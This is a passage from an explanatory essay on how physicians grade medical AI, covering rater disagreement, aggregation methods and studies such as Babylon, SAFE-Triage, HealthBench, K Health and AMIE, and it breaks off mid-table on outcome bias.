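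Physicians can also rank answers instead of scoring them. Xu and colleagues gave their judges nine cases, each with analyses by six AI models and three doctors. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when their orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. W ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 for overall rankings, but was below 0.3 in three of the nine cases for scores on separate qualities. Ranking makes judges compare answers directly, whereas a five-point scale produces many ties, but it can't show whether even the best answer is safe.

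### Babylon's three judges

In Babylon's 2018 study, seven GPs and the company's chatbot interviewed the same imaginary patients. A senior physician from outside the company and two in-house GPs then graded the resulting lists of diagnoses. The graders saw the lists in random order and did not know which came from the AI.

The researchers made the doctors choose their diagnoses from the conditions that Babylon's system covered, to hide the source of each answer. This may have helped the doctors find the right disease, which was always one of those conditions, but it may also have lowered their grades by preventing them from giving a fuller answer.

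| Judge | AI's lists "okay" or better | Range for the seven doctors | Doctors' average | AI's lists "excellent" | Doctors' average "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 83.0% | 78.2–97.9% | 90.4% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| First in-house GP | 52.0% | 76.9–93.8% | 84.0% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Second in-house GP | 53.0% | 51.3–82.4% | 71.1% | 36.0% | 32.4% |

With only the outside judge, the study would have found the AI 7 points behind the average doctor, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With only the first in-house GP, the gap would have been 32 points. Readers of either version couldn't have known how much the result depended on the judge. Several physicians should therefore grade the same answers independently, and the paper should report each one's results separately. The two harsher judges worked for Babylon, so loyalty to an employer doesn't explain the difference.

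Razzaki and colleagues describe the AI's lists as comparable in quality to the doctors' according to the outside judge and the second GP, because both judges' scores for the AI fell within the range of their scores for the doctors. However, the AI beat only one of the seven doctors on each judge's scores, the same doctor both times, and it beat none on the first GP's. The three judges disagreed widely about how many of the AI's lists were acceptable, but all ranked it last or second to last. Comparing the AI with doctors graded by the same judge removes much of the effect of that judge's strictness.

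How the AI compares with doctors also depends on the pass mark. The second GP rated 47% of the AI's lists poor and 36% excellent, with few in between. By this GP's grades, the AI did worse than the average doctor if "okay" counts as a pass, but slightly better if only "excellent" does.

Three researchers wrote in a letter to *The Lancet* that the study did "not offer convincing evidence" that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse (MobiHealthNews, *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*). The quality grades are more consistent with that warning than with the word "comparable".

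Razzaki and colleagues suggest that some physicians dislike lists that are long or contain less relevant diseases, even when the right disease is included. When they adjusted the system to give more precise lists, it missed more diseases, but the in-house GPs graded it markedly higher. In the 2018 paper, they call this evidence anecdotal and say the study was too small to test the idea. They leave out the warning about the study's size in the journal version.

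The study's other figures give only limited support to the idea that length was the problem. Each case had one reference disease, so dividing average recall by average precision gives a typical length for the lists that included it, about 1.8 conditions for the AI and 1.9 for the doctors. A few very long lists could go unnoticed in such an average. But the doctor with the longest lists, about 2.7 conditions, still got 81.4% and 78.6% from the two in-house GPs, far more than the AI. The GPs may have objected more to which diseases the AI listed than to how many. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same list with and without its last entries.

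### SAFE-Triage

Heerschap and colleagues tested SAFE-Triage on two tools, using 40 vignettes based on American emergency department records. In the first, called the prompted tool here, GPT-5.2 handled every step from written instructions. In the second, the rule-based tool, a statistical model set the urgency level and a language model wrote the text. Each tool questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis, advice for the patient and a summary for clinicians.

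Two critical care clinicians graded 13 dimensions on a scale from 1 to 6, after practising on five cases and discussing their grades. Three dimensions covered clinical performance, six covered the conversation and four covered the summary.

| | Prompted tool | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all 13 dimensions | 5.75 | 4.63 |
| Average grade, diagnosis | 5.29 | 4.44 |
| Average grade, urgency advice | 5.35 | 4.25 |
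| **Same grade from both clinicians, all dimensions** | **67.9%** | **48.7%** |
| **Within one point, all dimensions** | **98.5%** | **88.8%** |
| Same grade, diagnosis | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Within one point, diagnosis | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Same grade, urgency advice | 17.5% | 37.5% |

Agreement on the easier dimensions considerably raises the overall figure for the prompted tool. The clinicians gave the same grade for clarity in 95% of cases but for diagnosis in only 17.5%, about the rate expected if two people chose among six grades at random. However, 95% of their diagnosis grades were within one point of each other, compared with 44% for random choices, which shows that they were not guessing. In most cases their diagnosis grades differed by exactly one point, as they would if one clinician were slightly stricter throughout.

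Agreement within one point is easy to reach when most grades are 5 or 6. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, a study of AI-written medical notes, two groups of evaluators were within one point on 96% to 100% of notes, yet the ICC was never above 0.35 and was close to zero for several qualities. The ICC was probably low partly because the notes differed so little in quality, but the evaluators could not reliably tell better notes from worse ones.

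When the two SAFE-Triage clinicians' grades were three or more points apart, they settled the grade by adjudication. This happened for 21 of 1,040 pairs of grades, 19 of them for the rule-based tool. The researchers averaged the other pairs, including 45 that were two points apart. For urgency advice, a 4 means generally reasonable and a 2 means inappropriate advice that could delay proper care, so averaging a 4 and a 2 to get a 3 hides a disagreement about safety.

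Taking the median can also hide a low grade. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, three evaluators graded each case and the researchers used the middle grade. Grades of 5, 5 and 2 would become a 5, even if only the third evaluator had noticed a danger. A safer rule is to review every answer that any evaluator considers unsafe, whatever its combined grade.

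The clinicians knew which tool they were grading. After grading each case, they rewrote the rule-based tool's output, but not the prompted tool's, to create a reference version. Correcting the rule-based tool's output 40 times may have made them more alert to its faults.

The instructions also told the clinicians to grade each tool before looking at the patient's full record, so they could miss what the tool had failed to find out. In one case, a man in his sixties had back pain, and his record mentioned leg weakness and loss of bowel control, possible signs of pressure on the spinal nerves. The rule-based tool asked about these kinds of symptoms in all 20 repeated runs, but the simulated patient never said yes. The tool diagnosed low back pain and set the urgency two levels too low. A clinician who read only that conversation could reasonably have approved the tool's answer.

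Two emergency physicians later graded all 40 cases for both tools. They also rated the prompted tool higher, by 5.41 to 4.53, but they could see the first clinicians' scores, so this is not independent confirmation. Their disagreements are more informative. They gave the prompted tool 5.12 for prudence despite seeing the first clinicians' 5.91, and the two physicians' grades matched exactly only 33.5% of the time for the prompted tool and 19.4% for the rule-based one.

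### Grades and measured accuracy

Heerschap and colleagues also compared both tools' urgency levels with those that triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 real emergency patients. The scale runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The last column, calculated from the number of patients at each level, shows the result of answering "level 2" every time.

| | Prompted tool | Rule-based tool | "Level 2" for everyone |
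|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Exact match or one level more urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% | 39.6% |

The prompted tool had better grades and better accuracy than the other tool, although it overtriaged slightly more. With only two tools, however, the two rankings had an even chance of agreeing by luck. The tests also measured different things, because the clinicians graded advice given after a conversation, while the accuracy test used triage levels that the tools set directly from the records of 10,030 patients.

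Xu and colleagues compared physicians' grades with accuracy for six models, using a separate set of difficult diagnostic cases. More accurate models generally got higher grades, though the gains seemed to shrink among the most accurate models. The curve fitted to these results has an R² of 0.97, but a flexible curve nearly always fits six points almost perfectly.

The grades were less informative about each tool's safety. The clinicians gave the rule-based tool's urgency advice an average of 4.25, slightly better than "generally reasonable". Yet on the real records, it matched the nurses' level less often than a system that always answered "level 2". Even its 42.8% match rate is probably too high, because the researchers had fitted the statistical model to the same patients. When they held back a fifth of the records from fitting, it scored 39.6% on those records.

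The tools did worst with the most urgent patients, those at level 1. The prompted tool undertriaged 67.1% of them, nearly always by one level. The rule-based tool undertriaged 85.1% of them and placed 45.1% of them at level 3 or lower. Some of these differences may not be errors, because the nurses could see the patients and measure their vital signs, while the tools could not. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and only 43 were at level 4 or 5, so the test can't show whether either tool would recognise someone who could safely stay at home.

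## Why physicians disagree and how a study can use it

Physicians who judge the same case can disagree for at least five reasons. Some of the disagreement is error that a study should remove, and some is information about medicine that it should keep.

| Source | Example from the calf case | How a study can detect it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A physician overlooks the long flight | The same physician answers differently on a second reading | Correcting the answer |
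| Unclear instruction | One physician rates how soon she should call a doctor, another how soon she needs a scan | Written reasons | Rewording the question |
| Missing fact | The vignette doesn't say whether a nearby clinic could scan her leg today | Disagreement falls among raters who receive the fact | Adding the fact |
| Strictness | One physician chooses a more urgent level in nearly every case | Averages differ when all raters judge the same cases | Adjusting for the difference |
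| Defensible clinical views | One physician would start treatment before the scan, another would wait | Disagreement survives repeats and extra facts | Keeping both answers |

### Repeats, crossed raters and written reasons

If each physician sees each case only once, researchers can't distinguish a slip from a firm opinion. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons answered the same 19 written cases twice. In 12 of them, at least 20% of the surgeons reversed their answer.

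Having physicians rate the same cases twice also provides a benchmark for disagreement between physicians. If reversals are pure chance, two surgeons with identical views will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answer. So if surgeons reverse themselves in 25% of cases and two surgeons disagree in 40%, the extra 15 points come from lasting differences between them. Researchers should leave several weeks between the two readings and change the order of the cases, since a physician who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

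Strictness is easiest to measure in a crossed design, where every physician rates every case. If different physicians rate different cases, one who recommends urgent care more often may have been given sicker patients. A crossed design with repeated ratings can also separate one-off slips from a physician's lasting view of a particular kind of case. Dlugos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an X-ray of the heart's arteries. That doctor could be no stricter than colleagues on average and still disagree with them about farmers.

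Researchers can test whether a missing fact matters by giving half the raters a version of the vignette that includes it. Raters' written reasons help researchers tell whether a disagreement comes from an unclear instruction or a real difference of opinion.

### Disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with written criteria for judging the AI's replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether one reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders.

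| Source of variation in the judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, specific to the individual case | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly physicians graded had little effect on how often they disagreed. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

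Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. But it must also include real differences in quality between the replies, which both graders may agree on. The published figures allow a rough split. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the part due to differences in physicians' strictness, disagreement about individual cases accounts for roughly 58% of the variation, and differences between replies for another 23%. The analysis can't show how much of the 58% comes from inconsistency within each physician, because no physician graded the same case twice.

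The researchers also tested whether uncertainty in the conversation explained the disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations as having reducible uncertainty, which more information could remove, or only irreducible uncertainty, where the medicine itself is unclear.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
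| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in cases with reducible uncertainty, yet reducible uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Both can be true because physicians still agreed in 72% of those cases, so the label does not reliably predict whether they will disagree on any one case.

If supplying the missing information brought the disagreement rate in those cases down to 13.2%, about 31% of all disagreements in the table would disappear. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the conversations may also differ in other ways, such as which criteria applied to them. The 3.4% doesn't measure this reduction, and filling gaps in vignettes looks much more worthwhile than it would from that figure alone.

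Irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement (odds ratio 1.01), perhaps because the physicians were judging replies rather than diagnosing cases. Two physicians who would choose different diagnoses for an unclear case can easily agree that a reply should have admitted the uncertainty. The result may not hold for physicians who have to choose a diagnosis or urgency level themselves.

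### Three psychiatrists

Strictness mattered much more in a study of AI replies to people with mental health problems, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing a five-point scale, then used it to grade 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities. The overall ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in grades came from real differences between the replies. No quality had an ICC above 0.295.

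In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail at this. Expert C looked for cultural context and wanted the AI to state its limits.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the AI had made its limits clear. Expert A's average grade was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist grading high when the others graded low. Alpha can also be negative when one rater is stricter than another. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's grades varied from reply to reply. The ICC for these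 grades was low but positive (0.087), which also suggests that the psychiatrists were not ranking the replies in opposite orders.

Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion could resolve such disagreements only by making someone abandon a clinical philosophy. But a clearer question might have resolved part of the disagreement about this quality. Expert C gave a high grade only if a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, while Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. All three experts could probably have agreed on whether a reply contained a reminder. The researchers could have asked separately whether it should contain one, which is a policy question.

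Disagreement was greatest for some of the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' grades differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm highest, but in its table hallucinations are slightly higher than both. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder is statistically significant (interval 0.02 to 0.26) but small for a five-point scale.

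The evidence that these differences follow schools of thought is also weaker than the interviews suggest. Each school had one representative, so the study can't separate a school's influence from one person's views. The paper is inconsistent about its scale, too. The methods section describes 5 as the best grade for every quality, but the results treat a high grade for harm as more harm. Expert C's average for severity of harm was 4.73. If 5 was best, C considered the replies less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, which contradicts the paper's description of C as consistently the most critical. It is more plausible that 5 was best, because otherwise C rated the average reply as nearly as harmful as the scale allowed.

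Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before grading. If a study included several psychiatrists who follow each approach, researchers could test whether those who share an approach agree more with each other than with psychiatrists who follow a different one.

### What each remedy loses

Suppose ten physicians rate the urgency of the calf case. Six choose same day, three choose emergency and one chooses within a week. The table shows how three possible AI answers would score. The average uses a scale from 1 for self-care to 4 for emergency.

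| Remedy | Same day | Emergency | Within a week | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The views of four physicians |
| Adjudication | Depends on the discussion | Depends on the discussion | Depends on the discussion | The original disagreement, unless it is published |
| Average (3.2) | 0.2 off | 0.8 off | 1.2 off | An answer that any physician actually gave |
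| Weighting by estimated reliability | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Some correct minority opinions |
| Accepting any answer from two or more physicians | Right | Right | Wrong | The difference between common and uncommon views |
| Reporting the full spread | 60% agree | 30% agree | 10% agree | A single right answer |

Adjudication works well for correcting slips but is less useful when physicians differ in their tolerance of risk. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that a third physician who settles a tie adds only one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

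Averaging Expert A's and Expert C's grades for stating the AI's limits would give about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard. A majority vote at least produces an answer that someone gave, but it gives the same result for a six-to-four split as for a unanimous vote.

Statistical models can give more weight to reliable raters. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes *STAPLE*, which combines several experts' outlines on a medical image by estimating the true outline and each expert's error rates together. *STABLEVAL* (2026) applies a similar idea to ratings of AI systems, estimating each rater's strictness and reliability and each item's ambiguity. If nobody knows the true answers, such models have to estimate reliability largely from agreement with the other raters, so a specialist who alone recognises a rare disease can look unreliable.

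A statistical model can also estimate how likely it is that a panel's majority reflects the majority of physicians in general. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty that more or better raters could reduce from uncertainty that remains because the case contains too little information. Suppose three of five physicians choose "same day" over "emergency". If every possible split of opinion was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most physicians in general prefer "same day" is 66%. If 30 of 50 choose it, the chance rises to 92%. The larger panel makes the majority answer more certain, but 40% of its members still disagree with it.

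When Stutz and colleagues applied such models to skin conditions, the AI systems' scores changed by several percentage points depending on how much the researchers trusted the raters, enough to affect which system looked best. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) favours measures that score an AI directly against the full spread of physicians' answers. A good default is to publish every physician's answer and the overall spread, and to use a majority vote only for the headline score. Readers who prefer another way of handling disagreement can then apply it themselves.

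### The highest score an AI can reach

The limit that disagreement among physicians puts on an AI's score depends on the reference answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no cases. Physicians as a whole are unanimous on 60, split 80 to 20 on another 20, and split 60 to 40 on the remaining 20.

| | Scored against the majority answers | Scored against one physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI that always gives the majority answer | 100% | 88% |
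| Typical physician | 88% | 84% |

If one physician wrote the reference answers, even a perfect AI can't be expected to score above 88%, and a score of 86% would be better than a typical physician's.

Elangovan and colleagues say that when 60% of experts support the majority answer, the expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines. This is true of a rater who gives each answer as often as the experts do, but a system that predicts the majority answer well can score higher. They are right, however, that disagreement among experts hides differences in ability. They compared three radiologists with Google's Gemini 3, which now has a successor, on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. The table shows how accurately each recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

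| Labelling radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The gap is 5 points on the most disputed images and 26 points on the undisputed ones. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, found a similar pattern for top-three diagnoses of skin conditions. In one of their two datasets, dermatologists scored 91.5% and an older AI system scored 81.6% when the reference panel was unanimous. When only two of the three panel members agreed, both scored 74.6%. A study made up mostly of disputed cases could therefore make a mediocre system look as good as a specialist. Reporting results separately for each level of agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, makes this mistake much harder to make.

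### Within the range of physicians' answers

If competent physicians give several answers, it seems unfair to fail an AI for giving one of them. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, therefore compare the AI's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other:

relative score = average agreement between the AI and each physician / average agreement between two physicians

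Seven physicians each gave three diagnoses for 360 medical dialogues, and so did the AI models. A score of 1 means that the AI agrees with physicians as much as they agree with each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.15 for first diagnoses and 1.16 for lists of three.

An AI can score above 1 without having better judgment than a physician. If 60% of physicians give one answer and 40% another, two physicians chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An AI that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen physician 60% of the time, so its relative score is 0.60/0.52, or about 1.15.

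Kopanichuk and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" version, which compares the AI's agreement with its closest physician to the agreement between the two physicians who differ most. One physician with unusual opinions could make this test very easy to pass, but in their study two of the eight models failed it for lists of three diagnoses.

Another fair comparison leaves out one physician at a time and scores both that physician and the AI against the rest of the panel. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used this design with three dermatologists. The design needs complete answers from every physician, and because of how the public dataset stored the diagnoses, the researchers could use only 78 of 318 suitable cases. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the rest, so the test was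 probably harder than one using all 318.

The simplest rule, accepting any answer that at least one physician gave, is dangerous for urgency advice. Suppose each of five physicians undertriages 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them will then undertriage 41% of cases. An AI that always gave the panel's least urgent answer would undertriage the same 41%, yet all its answers would fall within the physicians' range. A study that uses a range should therefore also report how often the AI's answers fall at the less urgent end of that range.

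An answer can also fall within the range of physicians' answers and be wrong, because most physicians may make the same error. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly physicians. One scenario described a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive urine culture, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance that he had an infection was 80%, but the chance based on research evidence was at most 8.3%. About 71% of them would have prescribed antibiotics. An AI that did the same would be well within the range, but it would be giving the patient a drug he almost certainly didn't need. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar error in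 Istanbul, where 414 family physicians overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios they received.

Physicians and AI systems can also fail on the same cases. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, showed six experienced dermatologists 190 magnified skin images that five image-recognition networks had all misclassified. The dermatologists agreed more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa 0.275), but in the 152 cases with a majority diagnosis, the majority was right in only 45 (29.6%). It mistook 18 of 58 melanomas, which are dangerous skin cancers, for ordinary moles.

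These images were unusually hard, and some were blurred. A dermatologist in a clinic could also examine the patient and order a biopsy. Biopsies had confirmed most of the diagnoses that the researchers could trace, although pathologists don't always agree on skin samples either. If the dermatologists' majority had been the reference standard, an AI that called those 18 melanomas moles would have been marked correct each time. An AI that gave the dataset's diagnosis for all 152 images would have scored 29.6%.

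Researchers can guard against shared errors by including some cases with a biopsy result, a later diagnosis or a firm guideline, and scoring the AI on them separately. If the AI agrees with the panel but does badly on these cases, the panel's range is too wide.

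## Physician review of real patients' records

Physicians can also judge AI advice on real visits, where a later scan or return appointment sometimes settles the diagnosis. But doctors don't write records for testing software, so a record may lack details that a test needs. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf were a real patient whose doctor diagnosed a muscle strain and never wrote down the long flight. A researcher who took the reference answer from her record would mark an AI wrong for putting a blood clot first. If she went to another hospital two weeks later with a clot in her lung, the first clinic might never find out. Even if it did, a reviewer who read about the clot would struggle to judge the first doctor's decision fairly.

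### K Health's system in a virtual clinic

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2025), examines an American virtual urgent care clinic. Patients there first answer about 25 questions from an AI system made by K Health. The system suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor then sees the patient by video.

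The researchers started with 1,023 visits from the summer of 2024. They kept the 733 that were for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because the AI had done well on these in earlier research. They then removed 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI had withheld its advice and 45 handled by a clinician who wasn't a physician, which left 461.

When the AI is unsure whether a patient needs the emergency department, it withholds its advice and tells the doctor only to consider sending the patient there. That is sensible, but it means the researchers scored the AI only on visits where it was fairly confident. It withheld advice in about one in five visits with complete records.

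Four physicians, each with at least ten years' experience in family, internal or emergency medicine, reviewed all 199 visits in which the doctor's decisions differed from the AI's, and a random 85 of the 262 in which they matched. The researchers weighted the 85 to represent all 262. For each visit, two reviewers independently read the patient's answers, the transcript of the video call and the doctor's decisions, which took about 20 minutes, and then graded both the AI and the doctor.

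| Grade | Example | AI | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Urine tests for a patient with repeated urinary infections | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | A throat culture when a bacterial infection is unlikely | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | Antibiotics for a viral infection | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | Failing to send an apparently urgent case to the emergency department | 2.8% | 4.6% |

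The AI got the better grade in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for almost two thirds of this difference. Reviewers often marked doctors down for treating patients without ordering tests, so much of the AI's lead may come from following testing guidelines more strictly. The difference in potentially harmful decisions, about 13 visits against 21, could be due to chance.

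A third reviewer joined when the first two reviewers' grades for either the AI or the doctor were at least two levels apart. This happened in 114 of the 199 visits with differing decisions (57%). The three then discussed the visit and each recorded a final grade. The average kappa between reviewers was 0.756, but Zeltzer and colleagues calculated it from these final grades, so agreement before the discussions was almost certainly much lower.

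The reviewers could tell which advice came from the AI because its format was different. K Health funded the study, and the paper lists grading the visits among the tasks K Health employees carried out, so at least some reviewers were probably not outside physicians. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai, the hospital group that runs the clinic with K Health, designed the study and led the interpretation.

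The treating doctors weren't independent of the AI either, because they could read its advice by scrolling down the page. Nobody recorded whether they did, so the study can't show how the AI compares with doctors working alone. It also has no follow-up data, so a grade of "optimal" means the reviewers approved of a decision, not that the patient recovered.

### Ada in an emergency department

Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, asked emergency patients in Rhode Island to use the Ada app before they saw a doctor. The data are from 2019, so the scores are dated, but it is still difficult to find a reference answer in a hospital record.

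The researchers could test the app's diagnoses on 30 of the 40 patients who took part. Of the 33 patients with complete data, 11 left with only a symptom as their diagnosis, such as "chest pain" (six patients). Emergency doctors often rule out the dangerous causes and leave the rest to the patient's own doctor. The researchers kept the chest pain cases by accepting "heart attack" as correct whenever the hospital had tested for one, even if the result was negative, so the app could be marked correct for a wrong diagnosis.

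Three independent emergency physicians read the symptoms that patients had entered in the Ada app. Each gave up to three diagnoses without seeing the app's suggestions or the hospital's diagnosis.

| | First diagnosis matched | One of the top three matched | 95% interval for the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | **30%** | **63%** | **46–81%** |
| Physician 1 | 40% | 70% | 54–86% |
| Physician 2 | 57% | 70% | 54–86% |
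| Physician 3 | 43% | 67% | 50–84% |
| **Physicians' average** | **47%** | **69%** | **59–78%** |

Ada's top-three score differs from the physicians' average by less than two patients out of 30. The interval for the physicians' average is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 90 answers about 30 patients were independent. Correcting this widens it to roughly 55% to 83%. By a similar calculation, the true gap could be from about 24 points in the physicians' favour to 12 in Ada's. The study is far too small to show whether the app was as good as the physicians or worse.

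Matches were easier to get than in most vignette studies, since the records listed an average of 2.5 diagnoses per patient and matching any one of them counted. But the physicians couldn't ask the patients anything, so 69% probably understates their ability.

The three physicians then reviewed Ada's urgency advice for 37 patients. All three considered it unsafe for two patients (5%), at least two did for five patients (14%), and at least one did for eight (22%). None of the five patients whose advice the majority considered unsafe came to harm in the emergency department. But they were already in hospital, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had been at home and followed the app's advice.

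### Doctronic's 500 visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examines 500 telehealth visits from March 2025. An AI system called Doctronic interviewed each patient and wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a plan. A physician or other licensed clinician then received the note and saw the patient by video. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the two treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%, but a language model made both judgments.

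A single physician reviewed the 97 visits in which the language model had found different first diagnoses. (A match rate of 81%, or 405 visits, would leave only 95, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.)

| The physician's verdict | Visits | Share of the 97 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 | 36.1% | 7.0% |
| Clinician's note better | 9 | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 | 37.1% | 7.2% |
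| Impossible to say | 17 | 17.5% | 3.4% |

The AI's lead of 35 to 9 therefore rests on one reviewer's opinion. After a few pairs, the reviewer could also tell which notes were the AI's by their uniform style. All the authors own shares in Doctronic, and the paper doesn't say whether the reviewer worked for the company.

The clinicians had the AI's note before they met the patient, so they may have adopted its diagnosis. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". If the AI and the clinician made the same mistake, the visit would count as a match and the reviewing physician would never see it.

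Clinicians can also learn things that the AI did not. In one published pair of notes, the AI ranked a viral infection first for a woman with a sore throat. The clinician learned that her daughter had just had strep throat, a bacterial infection, and diagnosed strep in the mother too. The AI's note doesn't mention the daughter. Neither note contains a strep test result, so a reviewer can't tell which diagnosis was right.

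### Using what happened later

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Google's AMIE interviewed 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. The researchers waited eight weeks after the visits to see how the illnesses developed. Three internists who had not seen AMIE's output then read the patients' records and chose the final diagnoses. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the final one in 75% of cases.

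A test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52, the reference answer was a doctor's opinion, and the clinic's doctors had received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. If a doctor accepted a suggestion and the patient got better without further tests, the internists would probably have recorded it as the final diagnosis, even though they didn't see AMIE's output. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test, as one would expect if its suggestions had influenced the reference diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant and those patients may have had easier complaints.

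*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 randomly selected patients admitted to a Boston hospital from its emergency department. The AI played no part in their care. Two physicians set the final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. Two other physicians and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, each listed up to five diagnoses at three earlier points, using only the information available at the time. The table shows how often each list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

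| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the information given to o1 and the physicians included the treating doctors' own reasoning from the second point onwards, and also their assessment and plan at admission. Both o1 and the physicians could therefore score well by repeating a correct assessment. The triage scores are the best test of independent diagnosis, although even at triage the nurse had recorded a presumptive diagnosis.

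The two physicians who had set the final diagnoses also graded the lists on a scale from 0 to 5. They had already agreed on the correct diagnoses but could still differ on how much credit a near miss deserved, and they gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51).

### Judging a decision when the outcome is known

Reviewers need to know the outcome to decide whether a diagnosis was correct, but knowing it can distort their view of whether a decision was reasonable at the time. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes hindsight bias, in which people who know the correct diagnosis tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A related problem, outcome bias, is judging a decision by how things turned out.

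*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured both biases in 191 Dutch physicians. Each physician read four cases describing the patient and the care given. Each case was randomly assigned a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The table shows how many physicians rated the care adequate.

| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
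|---|---|---|---|
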